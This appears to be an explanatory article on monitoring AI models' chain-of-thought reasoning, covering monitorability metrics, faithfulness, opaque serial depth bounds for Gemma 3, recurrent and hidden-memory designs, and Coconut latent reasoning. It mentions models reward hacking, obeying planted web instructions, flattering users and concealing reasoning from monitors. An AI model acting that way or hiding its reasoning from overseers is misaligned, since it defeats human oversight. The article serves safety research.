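# Chain-of-thought monitorability: what an AI system's architecture must provide

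## What it means to monitor a model's written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing an AI system by reading its chain of thought (CoT), the text it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The monitor is usually another AI model that flags anything suspicious in this text, so that the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their training rewards or follow malicious instructions planted in a web page, they often write explicitly that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

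Developers adopted chains of thought because writing out reasoning makes models better at hard problems. The ability to monitor that reasoning was a by-product, and it could disappear if developers built models that did the same work without writing it down. Following a language model from a question to an answer helps show what keeps monitoring possible.

### From question to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at each position using that vector and the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The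 system picks a token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and starts the next pass at the first layer.

A model that must answer 62 × 79 immediately has only the layers between the question and the first digit, plus a few more passes while it writes the remaining digits. A model that can write out its steps first can record 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, then add the two numbers, which are now part of its input. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B, a small open model, doing this problem when instructed to write out the long multiplication. Both partial products were right, but the model gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. Anyone who can add can find the line with the error, whereas the answer 4,858 alone would show only that something went wrong.

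A model can use earlier positions when it computes later ones, but results from its upper layers can return to its lower layers only through a sampled token. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory that any long enough series of dependent steps has to use. How long the series must be depends on the architecture, and researchers measure this as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable point.

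Two stages of training shape what a model writes in its chain of thought. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human text, and it picks up the habit of using words in their ordinary senses. During reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. In reasoning models, the reward typically depends on the answer and not directly on the chain of thought. The chain of thought can therefore contain things the model would lose reward for showing to a user, such as an intention to cheat, but the reward also does nothing to keep the text legible.

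### A model, a reader and a property

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines a system as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can predict the features of the system's behaviour that are of interest. Monitorability therefore depends on the model, the monitor and the property the monitor is trying to detect.

Monitorability depends a good deal on which property is being monitored. Across 24 test environments, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models of late 2025 fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, a task that tests whether a model bends its judgement to please the user. Monitorability also differs between models, and newer models are not always more monitorable. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated the model less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

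Monitoring can fail at least partly because of the model that reads the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three OpenAI models judged security analyses of computer code. The jurors could see the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. They unanimously passed one analysis that rested on a buffer overflow that cannot happen, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human annotators agreed moderately with each other on one model's analyses (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's kappa with either annotator was about 0.15.

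When monitoring fails on the model's side, the relevant information is either missing from the text or written in a form the reader cannot follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores these separately, as coverage and legibility. A complete derivation in a foreign language or a cipher can get full marks for coverage and none for legibility. On hard benchmark questions that the models had answered correctly, all five models tested scored above 95% of the maximum on both measures. These scores describe ordinary behaviour, not the behaviour of a model trying to evade its monitor.

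OpenAI sums up monitoring performance in a score called g-mean². As Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, state it, the score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag. Suppose a model relies on a planted hint in 100 runs and does not rely on it in another 100. If the monitor flags 90 of the first group and does not flag 80 of the second, multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

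Accuracy would be a poor substitute for g-mean². If 5 runs in 100 are bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0. A monitor that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than chance.

Tests with planted hints have to account for the fact that a model may have given the hinted answer anyway, which a single run can't reveal. Suppose the hinted answer appears in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it. The hint then accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the hinted answers, so a useful monitor should flag at least that fraction. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) bases the true positive rate on this minimum and multiplies it by √(TNR without the hint × TNR with the hint), where TNR is the true negative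 rate. A monitor therefore gains little if it avoids false positives only in runs without the hint.

The score still depends on the accuracy of the labels used to compute it. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning often referred openly to a hint and the monitor flagged it, but a separate grader judged that the hint had not affected the final answer. Those flags counted as false alarms and lowered the score. OpenAI decided to drop the test from later system cards until it had better grading.

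### Why expect useful text at all

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing, so some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

Necessity is the sturdier reason, since a model cannot stop writing out its reasoning on tasks where it needs to do so to succeed. Multiplication gives a rough idea of where that need begins. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but that the frontier models of the time could not solve five-digit ones this way. The threshold differs between models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) measured necessity as a model's accuracy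 with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when forced to answer immediately. Most of their 11 models needed to write to find the remainder when a multi-digit product is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. This task is easier than computing the full product because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each factor. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this kind of measurement to 43 benchmarks.

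When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, that writing has been informative so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models maths questions they could not solve, together with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that took written work to decode. In 21,272 runs with these clues, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) counted three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

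Models also have a strong tendency at present to write out their reasoning. Dhoot and Hao found that concealment stayed below 30% for every pairing of model and task, including tasks the models could do silently. They reasonably worry that training against monitors could remove a behaviour that models do not need. Korbak and colleagues concede that no one knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their tendency to do so. Nor is it known whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. If a harmful act needs only a short thought, monitoring depends entirely on the model's tendency to write that thought down.

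### Monitorable is not the same as faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports every cause of the answer. Much of the scepticism about reading chains of thought is based on evidence that they are not faithful, and the evidence for that narrow point is good. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one internal path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes carrying the 1.

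How much an inaccurate explanation matters depends on what the reader is checking. It does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the sum is right. But Anthropic also describes Claude giving the cosine of a large number and claiming to have calculated it, though the researchers could find no sign of a calculation inside the model. A reader who wanted to know whether the model had done the work would be misled.

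A chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful to be monitored. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that doesn't write out 2 × 2 = 4 in the middle of a long multiplication. The text leaves out a step, so it is not fully faithful, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. METR considers a more extreme case, in which the text contains a false story. The model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the arithmetic still shows that the model used the clue. When METR ran an automatic detector on real chains of thought of varying faithfulness, it caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not, a g-mean² of about 0.955.

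Success at monitoring does not establish faithfulness, either. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly distinguished cases where an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer from cases where it had not. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result is no evidence that the reasoning text helped the monitor or that the text was accurate. Still, one practical reason to put monitorability first is that a monitor's hits and misses can be counted, whereas no one can measure faithfulness directly without a full reading of the model's internal computation, as Emmons and colleagues note.

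### Three questions for any system

What a system's architecture has to provide can be put as three questions:

1. Does it produce text?
2. Does the hard part of the work pass through that text at inference time, meaning while the system is answering?
3. Can whatever is not text be translated into something a person can read?

A model's written text doesn't necessarily show how it reached its answer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered maths problems without reasoning first. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when meaningless filler, such as a run of numbers, was placed before the answer. The filler is legible but contains nothing about the problem; the extra positions give the model more hidden states to compute with. Text that looks like reasoning can also have no effect on the answer. For example, a model might settle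 on 4,898 internally and then write out 558 and 4,340 as if it had added them. One check is to change the 558 to 568 and let the model continue. If the total stays at 4,898, the written line probably played no part in it.

There is some evidence that models use written arithmetic to reach their answers. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) concluded that models work out intermediate results in multi-step problems as they write them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) retested this with stricter controls and found no evidence that models had the intermediate value before the chain of thought began, although its method could not settle the question at every position.

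A model's reasoning may be unreadable even when it passes through text. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could use tokens with private meanings that nobody can decode. They think pretraining on human language makes this unlikely by default, but long reinforcement learning could weaken the model's habit of using words with their ordinary meanings. Even when the hard part of the reasoning is written in plain English, the model still computes in its hidden states between one word and the next, so a short step of reasoning could happen there without appearing in the text.

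The remaining approach is translation, which matters most for designs such as Coconut, where the model feeds vectors back to itself instead of words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a separate translator that turns unreadable reasoning into text for the monitor. The reasoning model does not need the translator to work, which shields the translator from most pressures to hide things but also means that a wrong translation would not affect the answer. Since a translation can be fluent and still wrong, the translator needs its own tests. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged that interpretability methods could not yet replace reading the chain of thought. Until they can, it advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures in which the model must write in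 order to reason at length.

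## Gemma 3: how much an ordinary transformer can compute between words

An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, has to write in order to reason at length. This is because information inside the network moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. Suppose a model with 26 layers is working on the fiftieth token of a text. Layer 10 at that position uses the output of layer 9 at the same position and at the 49 positions before it. A result that first appears in layer 20 can reach layers 21 to 26 at that position and every later one, but it cannot return to layer 10 inside the network.

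Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the sampled token, which enters the bottom of the network on the next pass. Models store results from earlier passes to avoid recomputing them, but each layer still reads only what the layer below it produced. If the 26-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, a chain of dependent steps can run through 26,000 layers if it uses the tokens, but only 26 if it doesn't, however long the text is.

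A token also carries little information. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits. A hidden state in the same model holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much. To keep a complicated intermediate result, a model has to spread it over many tokens.

Korbak and colleagues combine this bottleneck with the claim that people can, by default, understand what a model writes, and call the result the externalized reasoning property. The bottleneck forces long reasoning to use the text, but it doesn't make the text readable.

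### Shallow circuits and written steps

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to the time a job takes with unlimited helpers. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four people can each add a pair at the same time, then two can add the results and one can finish, so the depth is three. There is no obvious way to speed up repeated squaring like this, because each result depends on the one before. For example, starting from 13 and keeping only the last two digits after each squaring gives 69, 61, 21 and 41.

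*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) proved that shallow circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can. The depth of these circuits stays constant however long the input gets, and their size grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. They use threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

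The proof assumed a simplified kind of attention, in which each position attends equally to some of the other positions. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) removed this assumption for transformers whose numbers have about as many bits as the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) then showed that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

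A transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, no matter how deep the circuit is. For example, the model could write the output of one gate per token and look up earlier outputs when a later gate takes them as inputs. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring, combining a series of permutations and working out the output of a given circuit, especially for transformers with few layers.

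According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. For a thousand-token input, that means roughly ten steps versus a thousand.

The content of the steps matters too. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that blank tokens make a shallow transformer more powerful, and that with enough of them it can solve every problem in TC⁰. The blanks give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't carry results from the top layers back to the bottom, so the model stays within TC⁰. The filler that raised Claude Opus 4.5's maths score would have helped in this limited way, by allowing more parallel computation.

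These limits constrain a model significantly only if some tractable problems have no shallow circuit. Complexity theorists conjecture that an ordinary program can solve some problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, that no low-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve. Nobody has proved this. In November 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues still described it as something complexity theorists believe, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) gives the example of working out what a student has mastered when each concept has others as prerequisites. It is a theorem that transformers stay within TC⁰, but whether this problem lies outside TC⁰ is open.

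One result is unconditional. The 2024 paper on written steps shows that a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits falls in a smaller class, AC⁰. Mathematicians have proved that some easy problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. That problem is very different from the planning that worries people who oversee AI systems.

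A proof of the wider conjecture would have to rule out every possible shallow circuit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the same obstacle for P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): a proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among much else, that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails. Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that this conjecture is about how many gates certain algebraic circuits need. It does not settle how deep circuits must be.

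Expert belief is good evidence here, but experts were recently wrong about a related question. The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, and Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% as a result. The depth conjecture doesn't depend on that hypothesis and still seems reasonable. If the conjecture is false, the theoretical case for written reasoning would weaken, but a model could use the shallow circuits only if training found them.

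These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so even a proof wouldn't establish how much a particular model with 26 or 62 layers can do before it has to write something down.

### A definition of depth for real networks

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind published *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, which proposes a way to measure how much a transformer can compute between words. They use circuit depth instead of a layer count, because circuit depth depends on the function a network computes and not on how engineers divide up the code. With a layer count, it is unclear whether a step that merely rescales a vector should count as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple matrix multiplication.

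In their circuits, each wire carries one number and each gate counts as one step. Some gates combine two numbers, using an operation for which the grouping of a long series makes no difference, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger number. The others apply a function to a single number, and that function must consist of smooth pieces (in technical terms, analytic ones). Exponentials, square roots and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, all qualify.

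The restriction on gates is essential because a gate that could do anything would compute the whole network in one step. The numbers must also have a fixed, ordinary precision, because one addition of numbers with enormously many digits could do a great deal of work.

The depth of a network is then the smallest depth that any permitted circuit can achieve:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

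Here f is the function that the network computes. The minimum runs over all circuits that compute f with size polynomial in S, the number of parameters. Taking the minimum prevents inefficient code from inflating the depth. For example, a program that adds eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but the function has a depth of only three.

The limit on size rules out lookup tables. A circuit that searched a list of the right outputs for every possible input would be fairly shallow, but it would need exponentially many gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other unnatural circuits may still fall within the limit, and suggest that for practical decisions experts could restrict the comparison to reasonable circuits. Sheffield and colleagues raise a more technical objection, that "polynomial in S" has no definite meaning for a single network of fixed size. Their own version,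 NLS depth, uses a flat cap of 10²⁶ gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process of generating an answer as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every new token. They mark the points in the circuit that people can read, and define opaque serial depth as the greatest depth between those points. Deciding which points count as readable takes judgement. For an ordinary transformer, they count every token, so no unreadable path is longer than one forward pass. The longest pass is the one that produces the final token, because attention then has the most text to cover.

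Finding the true minimum would mean searching through all possible circuits, which is infeasible for a real network. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network itself is nearly such a circuit, except that it adds many numbers at once and the rules allow adding only two. Each of its sums of n numbers can be replaced with a tree of pairwise additions, which takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The researchers' algorithm starts from each readable point and works back through the network. At every operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input, and it stops whenever it reaches another readable point.

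An upper bound is useful for reassurance because a model cannot do more dependent steps than the bound allows. The bound doesn't establish that the model does anything useful with those steps.

### A network with a depth of nine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output.

In the first hidden layer, each of the four neurons multiplies the input by its own weight. These multiplications happen in parallel, so they take one step. ReLU takes another, for a total of 2. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the four numbers it receives by their weights (1 step), adds the products in two rounds (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4. The output neuron multiplies four numbers by their weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

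2 + 4 + 3 = 9

Depth grows slowly as the network gets wider. With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the sums would take 12 steps each instead of 2, and the total depth would rise to 2 + 14 + 13 = 29. The layers would be about a thousand times as wide, but the network would be only about three times as deep. Each extra layer adds its full depth to the total, so depth follows the number of layers much more closely than the number of parameters.

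The example also shows how far an upper bound can lie above the minimum. A ReLU network with one input and one output computes a function of a single number whose graph consists of straight pieces. The rules permit any such function as one gate, so with the weights fixed, the minimum depth of this network is 1. Gemma takes in thousands of numbers and can't be reduced to one gate this way, but its bounds could still be well above the minimum.

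### The count for Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B has 26 blocks (often called layers), each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In 22 of the blocks, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens; in the other four, it covers the whole text. The hidden state has 1,152 numbers, so summing them takes 11 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the calculation from Gemma's published code, then checked it.

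Attention lets a position gather information from earlier ones. The model turns each hidden state into a query, a key and a value (12 steps) and normalises the queries and keys, which means rescaling them to a standard size (14). It adds information about word order and scales the queries (3), then compares the query with the keys (9). It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one (11), uses them to average the values (10) and passes the average through one more matrix (12). That makes 71 steps in a block with a 512-token window. The rest of the block looks like this:

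| Part of one block, 512-token window | Steps |
|---|---:|
| Four normalisations of a 1,152-number vector, 17 steps each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Two additions to the running hidden state | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

A block that attends to the whole text has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, because two of its sums run over all of them. The 22 short-window blocks contribute 22 × 169 = 3,718 steps. The other four contribute 604 + 8 log₂ T. Looking up the input token takes 19 steps, a final normalisation takes 17, and scoring the possible next tokens takes 12. The sum is

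Depth = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the depth is 4,490. Text length makes very little difference, since the depth is already 4,450 at 1,024 tokens.

The same method gives these upper bounds for the larger Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Blocks | Depth formula | Maximum text length used | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 32,768 | 4,490 |
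| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 128,000 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. So in this family, the larger models add far more parallel than serial computation between words.

Each of the 4,490 steps is a single piece of arithmetic, so the figure is not a count of thoughts. In a short-window block, 82 of the 169 steps only normalise vectors. The figure also depends heavily on the counting rules and on how hard someone looks for a shallow circuit. Sheffield and colleagues lowered the bound for the same model to 1,954, partly by using freer rules, under which a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values and so do several operations at once, and partly by finding a better circuit, which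 works out the normalisation factors during the matrix multiplications. Their count is lower even though it includes picking the highest-scoring token, which DeepMind's leaves out. A depth figure is therefore mainly useful for comparison with others calculated in the same way.

We also can't tell from the number which tasks are too long for one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions when their outcomes are uncertain, has no low-depth circuits if the usual conjectures hold. This suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan very far within a pass. But the result concerns the hardest cases of a general problem, and many real plans are easy, so we need experiments to find out what a given model can do without written reasoning. When a task does require written reasoning, models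 have generally struggled to keep that reasoning uninformative.

### Recurrent networks and hidden memory

The analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers designs that nobody has to build first, by asking how depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the length D of the hidden state. They write the answers in O notation, which gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. For an ordinary transformer the depth is

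O(L (log T + log D))

Each layer adds up numbers across the hidden state's D dimensions, which takes about log D steps, and across the text's T tokens, which takes about log T steps. The L layers run one after another, and this sequence of steps ends when the model outputs the next token.

A recurrent network passes information along the text differently. It keeps a state, a vector that it updates at every token, and the new state depends on the old one. An unreadable path can therefore go up a layer or along to the next token. It can go up at most L times and along at most T times, and each move takes about log D steps, so the depth is

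O((L + T) log D)

The recurrent formula uses the length of the text itself instead of its logarithm. Using Gemma 3 1B's dimensions and ignoring constant factors, the transformer formula gives 26 × (15 + 11) = 676, and the recurrent formula gives (26 + 32,768) × 11 = 360,734. A recurrent network could write perfectly readable tokens throughout, because its state can also carry information without passing it through the tokens.

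Many recent recurrent designs are less worrying than this formula suggests. Sheffield and colleagues discuss Mamba, which normally runs one token at a time but has a mathematically equivalent form that handles many tokens in parallel. Its state updates can be merged in pairs, much like adding a long list of numbers, so the text length adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. Since depth is a minimum over circuits, the parallel form sets the depth even when the model runs recurrently. DeltaNet layers can also be parallelized this way, with a somewhat larger overhead. Kimi K3, a recent open model that uses layers of this type, is moderately deeper than a standard transformer of its size, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. The full linear growth applies to networks whose updates can't be merged like this.

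Persistent hidden memory removes the bound. If a model can store vectors after one conversation and load them in the next, it can process a stored vector for a whole forward pass, store the result and repeat this later. Each round adds another pass to an unreadable chain, and L, T and D do not limit the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the bound for a model like Gemma 3 1B would be about 4.5 million steps. Counting the model's writes to memory would give a new bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to be reassuring. Memory that consists of readable text does not increase the depth.

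Sheffield and colleagues also count hidden memory towards depth, but they find it somewhat less concerning than a loop that runs at every step of reasoning, because the memory works over a longer timescale. Feeding vectors back in place of words creates such a loop and multiplies a transformer's depth by the number of vectors. The depth of a text diffusion model depends on whether its intermediate drafts count as readable.

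### The automatic calculator and mixture-of-experts models

Checking a new architecture by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that reads a network's code, written in Google's JAX framework, and calculates an upper bound on its depth in seconds. Rules for about 75 basic operations were enough to cover all of Gemma 3. Many of these operations, such as reshaping a table of numbers, only rearrange data and have a depth of zero. The program needs the architecture but no trained weights, so a developer could run it before spending anything on training.

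The calculator gives higher figures than the hand calculation:

| Model | Calculator | By hand | Excess in steps | Excess in per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5,728 | 4,490 | 1,238 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,958 | 6,206 | 1,752 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11,268 | 8,754 | 2,514 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,856 | 11,662 | 3,194 | 27 |

The excess of about 28% arises because the program follows the code as written and misses shortcuts that a person would notice. For example, a neuron with six inputs multiplies them by their weights (1 step), adds the products (3 steps) and then adds a constant (1 step), for a total of 5 steps. Adding seven numbers also takes only 3 steps, so including the constant in the sum reduces the total to 4.

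An error this consistent barely affects comparisons within the family. The 27B model is 2.59 times as deep as the 1B model by the calculator and 2.60 times by the hand calculation. But all four models share one basic design, so the error may not be as consistent for other designs. The true overestimate may also exceed 28%, because that figure is measured against the hand calculation, which is only an upper bound.

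Comparisons across designs are harder to interpret. An example is the researchers' test of a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer in which each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, or experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The test model had 64 experts per layer and used eight for each token, so about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters were active at a time. The calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, in which every token uses all the parameters.

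The two models differ in too many other ways for that. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 of the total 2.75. The calculation for the mixture-of-experts model also assumed a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma's assumed 128,000. Text length has little effect on Gemma's depth, because by the hand formula Gemma 3 12B at 512 tokens would still have a depth of 8,626, which is 128 steps below its maximum.

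After dividing by the number of layers, the mixture-of-experts model is still shallower, at about 146 steps per layer against Gemma's 235. Gemma's extra normalisations are a likelier cause than the experts. The normalisations on the queries and keys and at the end of each half-block take 50 steps per layer in the hand count, and a plainer transformer might have none of them. The experts work side by side, so using them in place of a single feed-forward network should change a layer's depth by only a few steps.

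Developers who spread parameters across experts may well choose to build fewer layers, which would make their models shallower, but they can also choose to build more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a calculator bound of 21,235 at 256,000 tokens for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters. That is higher than the bound for any of the four dense Gemma 3 models.

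## Coconut: reasoning in vectors instead of words

In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a sampled token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that restriction for part of a model's reasoning. Their method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), uses the last layer's hidden state as the next input without sampling a token. They call a vector used this way a continuous thought.

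Hao and colleagues wanted models to reason more efficiently by working without words and translating the results into language only when necessary. Most words in a chain of thought only keep the sentences fluent, while a few require hard planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each.

AI safety researchers often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". People also use the term more loosely for vectors that models might store as memories or send to each other. Continuous thoughts need not have anything like words or grammar, even though the name suggests a language. Researchers need experiments to find out whether they can decode Coconut's vectors.

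### One problem in both modes

Between one pass and the next, an ordinary model turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token, samples a token, and looks up its embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. Coconut skips these steps and uses the hidden state in place of the embedding. It can do this because the two vectors have the same length. In GPT-2, the 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that Hao and colleagues used in their main experiments, both are lists of 768 numbers.

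A special start token after the question switches the model into latent mode, and an end token switches it back to writing. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to decide when to end latent mode. It worked about as well as always using the same number of thoughts, so they used a fixed number.

One of their maths problems concerns a man called John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches. It grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the model has to work out what he pays in a year. With written reasoning, the sequence is:

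question → 4 − 2 = 2 → 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 → 12 ÷ 4 = 3 → 100 × 3 = 300 → answer: 300

With Coconut, it is:

question → start token → h₁ → h₂ → h₃ → h₄ → h₅ → h₆ → end token → answer: 300

In terms of what enters the bottom of the network before the answer, the Coconut sequence is

e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), e(start), h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, e(end)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the question and e(x) is the embedding of token x. The first thought, h₁, is the last hidden state at the start token. The second, h₂, is the last hidden state at the position where the model received h₁, and so on.

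Someone checking the written version can see that the grass takes four months to grow back and that John pays for three cuts a year, while someone checking the Coconut version sees only the question and the answer, 300.

### Replacing the written steps

Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. It first learned from examples with full written solutions. At each later stage, they deleted one more step from the beginning of the solution and put continuous thoughts in its place. For maths they used two thoughts per step, so the training example about John's lawn changed like this:

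| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Initial | Four written steps |
| 1 | Two thoughts, then steps 2 to 4 |
| 2 | Four thoughts, then steps 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Six thoughts, then step 4 |
| Final | Six thoughts |

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. Hao and colleagues calculated the loss only on the text that comes after the thoughts. The thoughts have no target of their own, so h₁ and h₂ only have to help the model predict that text and need not encode "4 − 2 = 2".

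The staged curriculum was essential. When the researchers trained the model on the final stage from the start, it solved 14.4% of the maths problems, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer immediately. So in 2024, a model had to learn from written reasoning before it could reason in vectors.

Training is also slow. The model can process every position in a written solution at the same time because the whole text is known in advance. Coconut has to compute h₁ before it can compute h₂, so an example with n thoughts takes n + 1 passes in sequence, or seven for the lawn problem.

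### Results on GPT-2

The experiments used three sets of problems. GSM8k consists of primary-school word problems. ProntoQA asks whether a statement follows from rules about invented categories, such as "every lorpus is floral". Hao and colleagues created ProsQA to require more searching. Each ProsQA problem is a network of about 23 people and categories, and the model has to work out which of two categories someone belongs to.

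The table shows accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's token counts include its six thoughts.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
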